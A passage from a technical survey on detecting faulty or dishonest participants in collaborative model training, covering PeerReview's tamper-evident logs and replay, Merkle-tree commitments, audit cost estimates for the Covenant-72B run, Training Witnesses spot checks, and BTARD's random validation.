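A now logs the message as received, together with B's authenticator, and returns an acknowledgement containing an authenticator for this new entry. B can use the acknowledgement to prove that A logged the message. An entry for a received message is valid only with the sender's authenticator, so B cannot pretend that A sent a slope of 11.

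### Exposing a forked log

If B equivocates and records both answers in one log, anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. B's best option is to keep two versions of the log that share the first two entries. In the version for A, B's own slope is 3 and the average is 3, while in the version for C, B's own slope is 12 and the average is (2 + 12 + 4)/3 = 6. The arithmetic is correct in both, so a witness who sees only one will find no mistake.

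To prevent this, participants forward all the authenticators they receive from B to B's witnesses. Each witness regularly picks the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and demands every log entry between them from B. The hashes in all the other authenticators must appear in that chain. B signed one hash for entry 4 in its message to A and a different one in its message to C. No single chain contains both, so any version B hands over will conflict with one of its own signatures.

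The witnesses also look in B's log for authenticators that B received from other participants, and send them to those participants' witnesses. Otherwise B could protect a faulty A by not passing on A's authenticators. This step takes many messages, because every witness of B contacts every witness of A.

### Replay by witnesses

Now suppose that B keeps a single log with the true inputs 2, 4 and 3, but sends a 6 to both A and C. The hash chain is intact. To find the fault, a witness requests all entries since its last audit and starts its own copy of B's program, the reference implementation, from a snapshot of B's state in the log. It feeds the logged inputs to the program and compares the outputs with those in the log, where it finds a 6 although the program produces a 3.

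If the program always gives the same output for the same inputs, B must have deviated from it. The witness publishes the log segment with B's authenticator, so anyone who doubts the verdict can repeat the replay instead of trusting the witness. The program itself serves as the description of correct behaviour, so nobody has to write a separate formal one.

### Silence, suspicion and the spread of evidence

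B may also ignore C's message or refuse to hand over its log. C cannot tell whether B is refusing or has a bad connection, so it sends a challenge to B's witnesses, who forward it to B. The challenge must contain enough evidence to convince others that a correct participant could answer it. Until B answers, other participants suspect B and can refuse to deal with it.

Participants regularly fetch the evidence that witnesses have collected about anyone they deal with, and check it themselves. As Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel set out in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, a 2006 paper that sketched PeerReview and proved its guarantees, there are four kinds of evidence against a participant:

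| Evidence against B | What it contains | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered message | A message addressed to B | Suspected until B acknowledges it |
| Unanswered audit | Two authenticators signed by B | Suspected until B supplies the entries between them |
| Inconsistent log | An authenticator and a log segment, both signed by B, with different hashes for the same entry | Exposed |
| Invalid behaviour | A signed log segment that fails replay, with its starting snapshot | Exposed |

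Exposure requires proof and is permanent, whereas suspicion means only that B has not yet answered and ends when B does. Participants may delete old log entries to save space, although Haeberlen and colleagues advise keeping them for months. After the deletion, exposed participants stay exposed, but suspected ones may become trusted again.

### Completeness and accuracy

PeerReview offers two guarantees. The first, completeness, covers faults that affect a correct participant. If a participant never acknowledges a correct participant's message, all correct participants eventually suspect it permanently. If a participant breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct participant, all correct participants eventually expose or permanently suspect either the culprit or one of its faulty accomplices.

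The guarantee covers accomplices because they can hide the original culprit. Suppose A sends B a message that A's program could not have produced, and B knowingly uses it to compute an average for C. If B logs the message, A's authenticator reaches A's witnesses. If B omits it, the remaining log entries do not produce the average that B sent, and C can expose B. A may then escape detection, but it loses an accomplice, which can happen only a limited number of times because the number of faulty participants is finite.

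Accuracy means that no correct participant ever exposes another correct participant or suspects it forever. Haeberlen and colleagues proved this by checking each kind of evidence. A correct participant can answer every valid challenge, because the requested log entries exist and it can still accept any message it has missed. It never signs two different hashes for the same sequence number, and its log always passes replay, so an attacker would have to forge its signature to frame it.

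Neither guarantee includes a deadline. In practice, the delay depends mainly on how often witnesses conduct audits, which was every ten seconds in the 2007 experiments.

### The six assumptions

These guarantees depend on the following conditions:

1. Every participant's program is deterministic.
2. A message between correct participants eventually arrives if the sender repeats it often enough.
3. Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, or an input that matches a given hash.
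4. Every participant has a signing key bound to a unique identity, and nobody can forge a correct participant's signature.
5. Witnesses have the reference implementation of every program they check, and it can save its state and restart from a saved one.
6. Each participant and its witnesses include at least one correct participant.

Accuracy depends on determinism. If a correct program can give two different results for the same inputs, a witness may get the other result and "prove" a fault that never happened. Programmers can often remove the causes by storing the starting value of a random-number generator in the snapshot, and by logging the times of events and the order in which parallel jobs finished. For the file server, Haeberlen and colleagues had to change 467 lines of the Linux operating system, partly because it placed data on the disk at random. Neural-network training can also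 give different results on different machines, because floating-point rounding varies between them.

Strong identities prevent an exposed participant from returning under a new name. Either a certificate that ties each key to one identity or another scheme that prevents Sybil attacks would be enough.

The sixth assumption, that each participant has at least one correct witness, is much weaker than the honest majority that robust aggregation needs. One correct witness is enough because others can check its evidence without trusting it. The 2006 paper compares detection with Byzantine fault tolerance, in which several machines run the same program so that the system keeps giving correct answers despite faults. Tolerating f faulty machines takes at least 3f + 1 machines, but detecting them takes only f + 1, so detection is possible even if 90% of the machines are faulty. If all of a faulty participant's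 witnesses are also faulty, its misbehaviour may go undetected, but correct participants still can't be falsely exposed.

### Costs and the number of witnesses

If every participant has ψ witnesses and serves as a witness for ψ others, it has to repeat the work of ψ participants in addition to its own. Its throughput should therefore fall to about

1 / (ψ + 1)

Haeberlen and colleagues confirmed this on four file servers with two witnesses each. Throughput fell to about one third, though during short bursts of requests the servers could postpone the audits and run at close to their normal speed. Signatures added a delay of about 1.5 milliseconds per request, which matters inside a data centre but hardly at all over the internet.

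The email experiment replayed a day of traffic from 25 real users. With five witnesses for each participant, average traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second per participant. Audit traffic grows in proportion to ψ, the number of witnesses per participant, and fork-check traffic grows with ψ². Each log grew by 14.4 megabytes per hour regardless of the number of witnesses.

PeerReview caught the faults deliberately introduced in its tests. In the email service, three faulty participants denied having a stored object. The other participants exposed them after their first false reply, even though the object's owner was already offline. In the streaming test, a viewer that refused to forward any video soon stopped receiving it. Another viewer forwarded video only when challenged. It still received most of the stream in time, but had to send more data than if it had cooperated from the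 start.

The overhead depends so heavily on ψ, the number of witnesses per participant, that this choice largely determines whether the method is practical. If up to a share φ of N participants may be faulty, each participant needs at least φN witnesses to guarantee that one of them is correct. With 100 participants and up to 30% faulty, that is 30 witnesses each. Far fewer are needed if the group accepts a small probability P_f that some participant has only faulty witnesses.

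If the witnesses are chosen at random, all ψ of them are faulty with a probability of about φ^ψ. The probability that all N participants have at least one correct witness is then (1 − φ^ψ)^N. Requiring this to be at least 1 − P_f gives

ψ = ⌈ ln(1 − (1 − P_f)^(1/N)) / ln φ ⌉

For N = 100, φ = 0.3 and P_f = 0.01, the logarithm in the numerator is about −9.21 and the one in the denominator about −1.20. Their ratio is 7.65, so eight witnesses are enough instead of 30. With eight, the failure probability is about 0.65%, while with seven it would be 2.2%. The number of witnesses needed grows logarithmically with N, so a network of 10,000 participants would need 12 witnesses per participant instead of 3,000.

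The calculation fails if attackers can influence who audits them. For peer-to-peer systems, Haeberlen and colleagues therefore assign witnesses by the similarity of their identifiers and require that participants not choose their own identifiers. Their system can also forward only a random sample of the authenticators, with a small chance of missing a fault. For the email service with 10% faulty participants, they estimated that the strict version would support about 130 participants on home connections. With both reductions and failure probabilities of one in a million, it would support more than 10,000.

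These savings do not solve the main problem for collaborative training, which is that witnesses would have to repeat almost all of the computation in a run. If each participant had eight witnesses who replayed everything, participants would have only about one ninth of their capacity left for new work. A run that keeps its GPUs busy around the clock also has no quiet periods for postponed audits.

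### What PeerReview cannot detect

Witnesses see only what passes through messages, so they cannot detect an overheating processor if the messages remain correct. They also miss a forbidden message between two faulty participants if it affects no one else. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such cases of little practical importance, since the faulty participants behave like correct ones towards everybody else.

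False inputs are a more serious limit. If a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, replay will confirm that its software processed that reading correctly. Only other evidence, such as a satellite image or a neighbouring station's reading, could reveal the error. Similarly, B could record a false slope of 12 as its own in a single log and send a 6 to both A and C, and the log would pass every check.

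Training partly solves this problem because a slope is computed. If the log identifies the weights and the batch, a witness can replay that computation too and find that the slope should have been 3. B could still falsify the batch, which witnesses can check only if the dataset is public.

A participant can also do harm while obeying the rules. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage system in which users declare how much space they will contribute. A user who contributes nothing is not faulty if the rules allow it, but if the rules set a minimum, witnesses can expose anyone who contributes less. Likewise, witnesses have no grounds to object to a harmful choice of training examples when the protocol lets participants choose their own, but if the protocol assigns the examples, any substitution is a fault that witnesses can detect.

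PeerReview detects faults only after they have affected a correct participant. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore consider it insufficient on its own when a fault can do irreversible damage, such as deleting every copy of a file. By the time C exposes B, C may already have applied the false average to its model.

### Which faults leave proof

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, later worked out which faults any such system can detect if messages are the only evidence and may take arbitrarily long to arrive. They divide all faults into four classes, two of which are undetectable. Non-observable faults are compatible with every participant having behaved correctly. With ambiguous faults, the correct participants know that something went wrong but cannot narrow it down to the group under suspicion. The detectable classes are commission faults, in which a participant sends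 messages that no correct participant would send, and omission faults, in which a participant fails to send a required message.

In their example, two participants each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, who reports a total of 23 to a fourth. At least one of the first three must be faulty, but the total does not show which, as with the sum of 18 in the three-participant round.

Of the two detectable classes of fault, omission faults can take more messages to detect than commission faults, because an omission never leaves a self-contained proof. The missing message may still arrive and clear the suspect. With at most f faulty participants, detecting commission faults can take f + 2 messages for every message of the original protocol, and detecting omission faults can take 3f + 4. If more than about half of the N participants may be faulty and all correct participants must agree on whom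 to suspect, detecting omission faults can take (N − 1)² messages, or 9,801 for 100 participants.

Later research on blockchains clarified when members can be blamed for silence. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose members vote on a common sequence of transactions. It proves that a protocol meeting the usual standards can identify those responsible for a standstill only if fewer than half of the members are malicious and the network is unreliable less than half of the time. Contradictory signatures prove misbehaviour whether or not these conditions hold. *SoK* (2026), a survey of designs based on the blockchain protocol Tendermint, notes that after a fork the network can confiscate the deposits of members who provably signed conflicting votes, without accusing any member who followed the protocol.

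A member can also be silent towards only a few others. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Vigil* that if a system allows for f faulty members, one that ignores at most f honest members cannot be told apart from an honest one. Outsiders can't rule out that the members complaining are faulty and only pretending to have received nothing. Relaxing the standard of proof is risky. In their tests with 2% message loss, a rule that accused anyone reported by f + 1 members wrongly accused 91.2% of the honest ones, while a rule requiring a majority wrongly accused 0.002%. An open training run over home connections should therefore be slow to punish participants for missing updates.

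### Cheaper signatures and unmodified software

Signing every message, as PeerReview does, can slow a system when participants exchange many small messages. *IA-CCF* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2022) describes an accountable ledger, a transaction record shared by a group of known organisations. Each machine signs once for a whole batch of transactions, and clients receive receipts that bind the signers to the ledger's history. If receipts contradict the ledger, an auditor can identify at least a third of the machines as culprits, even if every machine misbehaved. The system handled 47,841 transactions per second, while a variant that signed every message was about ten times slower. IA-CCF does not assign blame for failing to respond, and it may need a court or similar authority to force members to hand over the ledger. Training runs gain less from batching signatures because their messages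 are few and large.

Programmers also have to adapt their software to PeerReview. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues avoided this in *Accountable Virtual Machines* by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that logs every unpredictable event, such as the exact timing of an interrupt. They tested it on the online game Counterstrike. All 26 cheats they collected from the internet would have made replay fail, although a cheater could redesign 22 of them to escape detection, for example by feeding false mouse movements into the machine from outside. An audit also misses bugs in the game itself, because the reference copy contains the same bugs.

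Recording reduced the game's frame rate by 13%, but replaying the log took almost as long as playing the game. To save time, an auditor can check only some segments of the log, each starting from a saved snapshot. An error in an unchecked segment can alter the machine's state permanently, and every later segment will replay correctly from the altered state.

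## What a training log must record and what it costs to replay

PeerReview's witnesses check a log segment by starting the program from a saved state and feeding it the logged inputs. In a training run, that state can include the optimizer's running average of past slopes as well as the weights. Suppose C computes a slope of 4 for a weight of 0.50, and the newest slope counts for one tenth of the average. If the average was 4 before, it stays at 4, and a step size of 0.01 lowers the weight by 0.04. If the average was 0, it rises to 0.4, and the weight falls by only 0.004. An auditor with the right weight, examples and program but the wrong running average would compute a different update and accuse an honest participant.

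Compression adds another private ingredient. Participants in the Covenant-72B run sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in their pseudo-gradients, using a method that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, named SparseLoCo. Each participant keeps whatever it did not send in an error-feedback buffer e, and adds the buffer to its next pseudo-gradient Δ:

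a = β · e + Δ

update sent = Q(Top-k(a))

new e = a − update sent

Top-k keeps the k values farthest from zero, Q rounds them to a few levels, and β (0.95 in Covenant-72B) shrinks what was left over from earlier rounds. Suppose a participant may send only one of its two values. Its pseudo-gradient is (0.5, 0.4) and its buffer holds (0, 0.3), so a is (0.5, 0.685) and the participant sends the second value. An auditor who assumed an empty buffer would expect the first value.

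### The contents of the log

To repeat one participant's round, an auditor needs eight items. The table assumes a run on public data.

| Item | Who has it | What the log needs | What someone must keep in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Everyone | A hash | Occasional checkpoints |
| Optimizer state | Only the participant | A hash | The state at the start of the round, until the chance of an audit has passed |
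| Error-feedback buffer | Only the participant | A hash | The same |
| Batch indices | Everyone, if a public rule assigns them | The indices, or the seed that generates them | The dataset, once |
| Random seeds | The participant | The seeds themselves | Nothing more |
| Code version and settings | Everyone | A hash | Each version, once |
| Updates received | Everyone | Their hashes and a list of those that counted | One shared copy |
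| Update sent | Everyone | A signed hash | One shared copy |

The starting weights are public because all participants apply the same updates to the same model. Anyone can therefore reconstruct the weights of a past round from an earlier checkpoint and the updates between the two. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) used this method to let newcomers catch up in a smaller run with 1.2 billion weights. Participants wrote their updates to cloud storage that all the others could read, and the storage also gave each update a reliable timestamp.

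The log must record the settings because they can change during a run. In Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues held the step size for local training constant for 13,500 steps, because fewer participants than expected had joined and training needed more time. Later, when progress stalled, they lowered the step size for the averaged update from 1 to 0.65. An auditor who used the original configuration file would get wrong results from then on. The log must also record which updates counted, because that can change too. In each round, the run's scoring system, Gauntlet, selected some of the submitted updates, and the participants rescaled these before averaging them.

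Assigning batches by a public rule prevents participants from choosing convenient examples, but replay also requires them to train only on those batches. The 1.2-billion-weight run assigned examples by seed, participant and round, but participants could also train on others. Its designers welcomed this because the extra training could improve an update. In a replay, that training would look like a fault unless the log listed the additional examples and the rules allowed them.

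When the data is private, as in a hospital, the participant's position in its dataset is also part of the private state. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024) describes a system in which each organisation saves its optimizer state, its place in the data and the number of completed passes. The log can contain hashes of all three, but an outsider still cannot repeat the work.

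Without the private items, an auditor can check only how the group combined the updates. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed a public record for this check in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning*. The server adds a random mask to every accepted update, with all the masks summing to zero, and publishes the masked updates on a blockchain. Anyone can add them up and work backwards from the final model, which is also masked, to the signed initial one. This would expose a server that averaged incorrectly, but not a participant that invented its gradient.

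### Merkle trees

A plain hash of a large file has a practical drawback: checking it requires the whole file. A Merkle tree avoids this. The participant divides the data into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains. For four blocks:

h₁ = H(block 1), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Only the root goes into the log. If an auditor later asks for block 3, the participant sends the block with h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the block to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the logged root. The participant cannot substitute another block without finding two inputs with the same hash.

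The proof for one of n blocks contains about log₂ n hashes. For a million blocks and 32-byte hashes, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Two parties with different versions of the data can find a block on which they disagree in about 20 comparisons, starting with the roots, then the two hashes below, and so on down the tree. Verde, a system for settling disputes about training, searches a series of checkpoints in a similar way for the first step at which two parties disagree.

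The 1.2-billion-weight run used a simpler check. In every round, participants reported two weights from each tensor (a block of the model's weights), and a validator compared them with its own copy. This is enough to detect that a participant's model has drifted from the shared one. A Merkle root is smaller than these reports and commits the participant to every weight.

### Estimated costs for Covenant-72B

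The Covenant-72B model has 72.7 billion weights. At least 70 different participants contributed to its training over about 6,190 rounds, and each had at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. On average, 24.4 participants were active in a round and 16.9 of their updates counted, with a limit of 20. A round consisted of 20 minutes of computation and, on average, 70 seconds of communication. Each participant took 30 local steps per round and processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each step. Lidin and colleagues report connection speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads.

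The run kept no log for replay, so the costs below are estimates calculated from these settings, not measurements.

- **One update.** The weights form 17.76 million chunks of 4,096. Each chunk contributes 64 values, with 12 bits for a value's position and 2 for its size, or 112 bytes altogether. The total is 1.99 GB. An uncompressed chunk of 32-bit numbers would be 146 times larger, which agrees with the published compression ratio.
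- **Replaying one round.** The participant processed 30 × 192 × 2,048 = 11.8 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight and token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. This gives 5.1 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- **Private state.** AdamW keeps two running averages per weight, one of the slopes and one of their squares, and the error-feedback buffer adds a third number. At 32 bits each, they take up 873 GB.

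| Part of the audit | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| One participant's log entry for a round | About 1 kB |
| Its log for the whole run | About 6 MB |
| The 20 updates of a full round | 40 GB |
| All updates that counted during the run | Roughly 200 TB |
| Repeating one participant's round | 20 minutes on eight B200s |
| Uploading its private state | 17.6 hours, or 50 rounds |
| Downloading the same state at full speed | 3.9 hours, or 11 rounds |

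Keeping the log adds almost no work. The run already stored every update in the cloud for others to download, so keeping all 200 terabytes is mostly a matter of not deleting files. Hashing the private state at 10 GB per second would take 87 seconds, which is longer than the average communication phase, but a participant could do it in the background.

Replay requires substantial resources but is manageable on a small scale. An auditor with the same hardware could repeat one participant's work per round, adding about 5% to the computation of a full round. The main obstacle is the time needed to send the private state to the auditor, during which the group would apply 50 more updates to the model.

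The connection speeds are uncertain because they do not fit the reported communication time. Uploading a single 2 GB update at 110 megabits per second takes 145 seconds, twice the reported average for the whole communication phase. The figures agree much better if the speed limits applied to each of the eight GPUs rather than to the whole participant. Uploading the private state would then take about 2.2 hours, or six rounds. Storing the state in 16 bits would halve the upload time under either interpretation, but only if the participant also trained with the state in 16 bits, since the replay has to start from exactly the same values.

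Participants cannot keep every old state either, because one participant's states for all 6,190 rounds would fill 5.4 petabytes. The group must therefore decide soon after each round whom to audit, so that everyone else can delete their copies. Keeping one extra copy for the length of a round is much easier. Covenant-72B's participants already moved optimizer state and error-feedback buffers between the GPUs and main memory in every round to save space.

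### Reducing the transfer

With a Merkle tree, the participant doesn't have to send the whole error-feedback buffer. The participant uses the buffer only after the 30 local steps, when it compresses each chunk almost independently of the others (the chunks of a tensor share a small table of rounding levels). An auditor who has repeated the local steps can therefore request the buffer for a random sample of chunks and check which values the participant should have sent. A sample of a thousand chunks takes up 16 MB. With it, the auditor would almost certainly detect a falsification that affected 1% of all chunks, but probably not one confined to a handful.

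The same trick does not work for AdamW's running averages. They determine the first local step, which changes all the weights, and every later slope depends on them all. So the auditor needs both averages in full, and uploading these 582 GB would still take 11.8 hours.

The participants could instead share their optimizer states, so that everyone starts a round with the same averages. *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021) estimates that this doubles or triples communication compared with sending uncompressed updates alone. Covenant-72B compresses its updates, so two uncompressed averages would be almost 300 times as large as the update. Sarfi and colleagues mention several newer methods that share optimizer states to improve training, but decided against it to save bandwidth.

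Resetting the private state at fixed rounds requires no additional communication, because the auditor knows the starting state without receiving it. *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* proposes setting momentum to zero and the other running average to a constant at the start of every round, so that a participant needs nothing from earlier rounds. If the reset happens only every ten rounds, the auditor can replay all ten from the reset, which takes 200 minutes on the original hardware and checks every one of them. At the slower estimate of upload speed, recomputing the state is faster than transferring it for reset intervals of up to about 50 rounds.

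Resets also limit a weakness that partial audits have in accountable virtual machines. A participant that falsifies its state in an unaudited round passes every later replay. The error-feedback buffer is an especially convenient place to do this, because a large value planted there goes straight into a later update. Resets help because everyone knows that the buffer is empty afterward.

It is less clear how much resets harm the model. DiLoCo, the method SparseLoCo builds on, deliberately keeps each participant's optimizer state between rounds, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) found that keeping the state raised final accuracy by 5.7 percentage points in an image-recognition test with five participants whose data differed strongly. Runs that kept the state were slower for the first 30 rounds but overtook the others by round 50. A variant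 that stored the state in compressed form did about equally well with or without resets. This was one experiment with a single random seed, under conditions very unlike those of a language-model run on public text.

Covenant-72B's settings suggest that the optimizer state would be easier to do without than the error-feedback buffer. AdamW's two moving averages have decay factors of 0.9 and 0.95, so values from before a round retain only 4% and 21% of their influence after 30 steps. A reset would disturb the first steps, but the averages would soon recover. The buffer shrinks by 5% per round, so an unsent leftover is still about half its original size after 13 rounds.

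Sarfi and colleagues also found that the buffer takes over the role of DiLoCo's outer momentum, a running average of the group's past updates. Without that momentum, the loss of a model with 512 million weights rose from 2.760 to 2.868. DiLoCo's momentum depends only on the shared averages, so anyone could recompute it from the log. SparseLoCo saves bandwidth by replacing this public state with the buffer, which is private. A reasonable compromise would be to reset AdamW every round, check samples of the buffer, and clear it at longer intervals, but the effect on a model of this size is untested.

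### Training Witnesses

The private state does not have to travel at all if the replay takes place on the machine that already holds it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built such a system in September 2026 so that researchers can prove which data went into a model. It does the following for every training step:

1. It records a sketch (a kind of fingerprint) of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch.
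2. The trainer carries out the step, and the system records the new sketch and the new state hash.
3. A random number derived from these records determines whether a check follows. In the main tests, the probability was 1%.
4. If it does, the system repeats the step from the saved state. It compares the sketch, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.

The trainer must commit to the result before the draw that selects which steps to check, so it cannot cheat only on steps that will go unchecked. The records form a signed hash chain, with a new key for each signature. A verifier can read the whole chain without repeating the training. Additional hashes of short stretches of text let the verifier check whether a particular passage was in the training data.

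The sketch makes it affordable to record the weights at every step. For a matrix of weights θ whose rows have d entries, the system uses a fixed random matrix Q with d rows and only l columns, which are at right angles to one another. It computes

sketch = H(θQ)

so that l numbers represent each row of d weights. A change δ to a row leaves the sketch intact only if δQ = 0. With a random Q, this requires changing at least l + 1 weights in that row. If l is 10, a hidden change has to affect at least 11 weights, and the more weights it affects, the more likely the random comparison in step 4 is to hit one of them.

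For a single falsified step in which the optimizer state is correct, Liu and Sharma prove that, apart from a negligible term,

probability of escaping ≤ 1 − p · G / N

where p is the probability of a check, N the number of weights and G the smallest number of weights that such a hidden change can affect. G is l + 1 for every altered row. For a change to just one row of a model with two billion weights, G/N is close to zero, so the proof offers hardly any protection.

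The experiments are more encouraging. Liu and Sharma tried to make a model with 100 million weights behave differently on chosen texts without changing its sketch. The sketch still changed, and trying to suppress that change made it harder to alter the chosen outputs without damaging the model's other behaviour.

On two GPUs, training a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and needed at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. The system copies the optimizer state to main memory while the GPUs are working and deletes the copy if no check follows. Covenant-72B's model is 36 times larger, so copying at every step could be a heavier burden there. Liu and Sharma suggest saving the state only every N steps and replaying from the last save when necessary. If a save costs γ and repeating a step costs ε, the average cost per step is

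γ / N + ε · p · (N − 1) / 2

which is lowest when N is about √(2γ / (εp)). If saving costs as much as repeating a step and p is 1%, the best interval is 14 steps.

All of this depends on the small attestation program that makes the random draws and signs the records, which runs on a computer the trainer controls. In the theoretical version, a cryptographic proof shows that the program ran correctly. The practical version is faster because it relies instead on obfuscation, which hides the keys inside scrambled code. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate, extract or modify the program, and they describe their protection of the surrounding Python code as best-effort. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign a flawless record of training that never happened. PeerReview avoids this risk by running the check on other participants' machines, but this requires moving the state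 to them.

Training Witnesses also certifies only a single trainer's work. Its tests spread a model over several GPUs, but all of them belonged to the same trainer. In a shared run, the weights also change at the end of every round, when each participant applies the others' updates. A separate certificate could cover each participant's local steps between these changes. The group would then have to check that every certificate starts from the shared weights and that the update sent matches the certified result. Liu and Sharma did not test this, and the rate of checks would probably have to be higher, because at 1% per step, a participant that falsified all 30 local steps of a round would still have a 74% chance of escaping a check in that round.

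## Random audits by other participants

The spot checks in Training Witnesses run on the trainer's own computer and depend on a program that the trainer must not be able to alter. In a shared run, the other participants can run the checks instead, provided that nobody can predict who will check whom. Gorbunov and colleagues built their protocol, Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD), on this idea. It appears to be the published method that comes closest to combining robust aggregation, which limits the damage in any one step, with accountability, which removes attackers over many steps. BTARD's validators replay only a small random sample, unlike PeerReview's witnesses, which replay everything.

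### One round of BTARD

BTARD extends butterfly all-reduce, so each of the n participants averages one slice of the gradient. A round has six steps:

1. Each participant computes a gradient from the shared weights. A public seed determines its batch, so anyone can reconstruct the batch later.
2. It cuts the gradient into n slices and broadcasts a signed hash of each. Only then does it send the slices to the participants responsible for them, who compare them with the hashes.
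3. Each participant combines the n versions of its own slice by centered clipping, which limits how far any one version can pull the result. It broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
4. All participants jointly draw a random number.
5. This number determines a test of the averaging, the choice of m validators with one target each, and the seeds for the next batches.
6. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient from the round just finished, while the others compute new gradients.

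An attacker has to commit to its gradient in step 2, before it can know whether anyone will check it. It also can't tell two participants different things, because honest participants relay all broadcasts and ban anyone who signs two different hashes for the same item.

The draw must be one that nobody can steer. Each participant i picks a random string xᵢ and broadcasts

H(i ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ)

where sᵢ is a long random string that prevents others from finding xᵢ by trial and error. Once all the hashes have arrived, everyone reveals both strings, and the others check them. The participants then combine all the xᵢ bit by bit: a bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of participants have a 1 in that position. A single honest string makes the result unpredictable. Whoever reveals last does learn the result before the others, and could refuse to reveal its string in order to force a new draw. The group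 bans anyone who tries this and repeats the draw without them.

### Catching a dishonest aggregator

A validator can recompute a gradient from public data, but it would need every participant's version of a gradient slice to repeat another participant's averaging of that slice. If all participants collected these versions for every slice, each would download n complete gradients. BTARD instead tests the averaging with one number per participant per slice.

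When centered clipping has settled on a result x, the clipped differences between the participants' versions gᵢ and x cancel out:

Σ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

After the aggregators have committed to their results, the joint draw fixes a random direction z. Each participant broadcasts the projection of its own clipped difference onto z,

sᵢ = ⟨z, (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖)⟩

and everyone checks that the projections add up to zero.

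Suppose A, B and C hold the versions (2, 1), (3, 5) and (4, 3) of a slice with two weights, B is responsible for averaging it, and τ is large enough that no clipping occurs. The correct result is (3, 3). If z is (0.6, 0.8), the three projections are −2.2, 1.6 and 0.6, and their sum is zero. If B returns (4, 3) instead, the projections are −2.8, 1.0 and 0, and their sum is −1.8. B could escape detection with an error at right angles to z, but it had to commit to its result before it knew z.

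B can also falsely report its own projection as 2.8 instead of 1.0, which brings the sum back to zero. A validator that recomputes B's gradient will notice, because it can work out the correct projection from that gradient and B's published result. If C lies on B's behalf, B should have reported C, since B holds C's version of the slice. A validator that exposes C can therefore have both banned.

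Another check limits the errors that colluders can hide this way. Each participant reports whether the averaged slice is farther than a set distance from its own version. If more than half report that it is, everyone repeats the averaging.

### False accusations

When a validator accuses a participant, all participants recompute the accused's gradient before banning anyone. If the result matches the published hashes and projections, they ban the accuser. Otherwise, they ban the accused. They don't need to vote, because everyone does the same calculation on the same public data. Each accusation requires every participant to compute a full gradient, but it also removes at least one attacker, so q attackers can interrupt a run at most q times this way.

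Some offences leave nothing to recompute. An attacker may, for example, refuse to send its slice to one particular participant. The victim can then have the attacker removed without proof, but has to leave the run as well. Gorbunov and colleagues argue that a dishonest minority gains nothing by abusing this rule, because its share can only fall:

(δn − 1) / (n − 2) < δ for δ < 1/2

With 7 attackers among 16 participants, removing one attacker together with one honest participant lowers the attackers' share from 43.8% to 42.9%. But removing all seven attackers this way leaves only two participants. The argument for removing both also assumes that honest participants never appear to break the rules. Over home connections, a lost message between two honest participants could get both removed.

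A dishonest validator can also approve an accomplice's false gradient without checking it, at no risk to either of them. The random draw can still produce such pairings, but it keeps attackers from knowing about them in advance.

### Experiments and overhead

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants, 7 of them Byzantine. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the group banned them. When randomly chosen as validators, they never accused anyone. The attacks included reversed gradients multiplied by 1,000, gradients from 1,000 steps earlier, wrong labels, and the attacks from *Fall of Empires* and *A Little Is Enough*.

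The group usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator per step, training recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough". Recovering from that one required two validators, which amount to one eighth of the group's computing power. Most of the other defences tested, which included the median and centered clipping on a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks. Without attackers, BTARD with strong clipping had a final accuracy 0.6% lower than that of ordinary all-reduce, and BTARD with weak clipping had one 0.1% higher.

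The second model was ALBERT-large, a language model trained on text from Wikipedia. With 7 attackers among 16 machines and one validator, some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered in much less time than retraining it to the same point would have taken. These runs left out the two subtler attacks, because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication at every step. In a larger test with 31 attackers among 64 machines and four validators, the group banned all the attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the model returned to its normal learning curve after about 150. This test had one run for each of two attacks.

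Each participant's traffic per step is of order d + n², where d is the number of weights and n is the number of participants. The d term is the traffic of ordinary all-reduce. The n² term comes from the hashes and projections, since each participant broadcasts a few numbers for each of n slices. With 1,000 participants, that is a few million numbers, which is small compared with a gradient of several billion.

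Centered clipping also took little time compared with an ALBERT-large step, which lasted 28.6 seconds on average. Without attacks, clipping needed at most ten passes, which took 0.60 seconds on an eight-core processor or 0.06 seconds on a GPU. During attacks, the number of passes rose two- to threefold. The joint draw and the checks can run in the background while participants compute their next gradients.

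### How often to check

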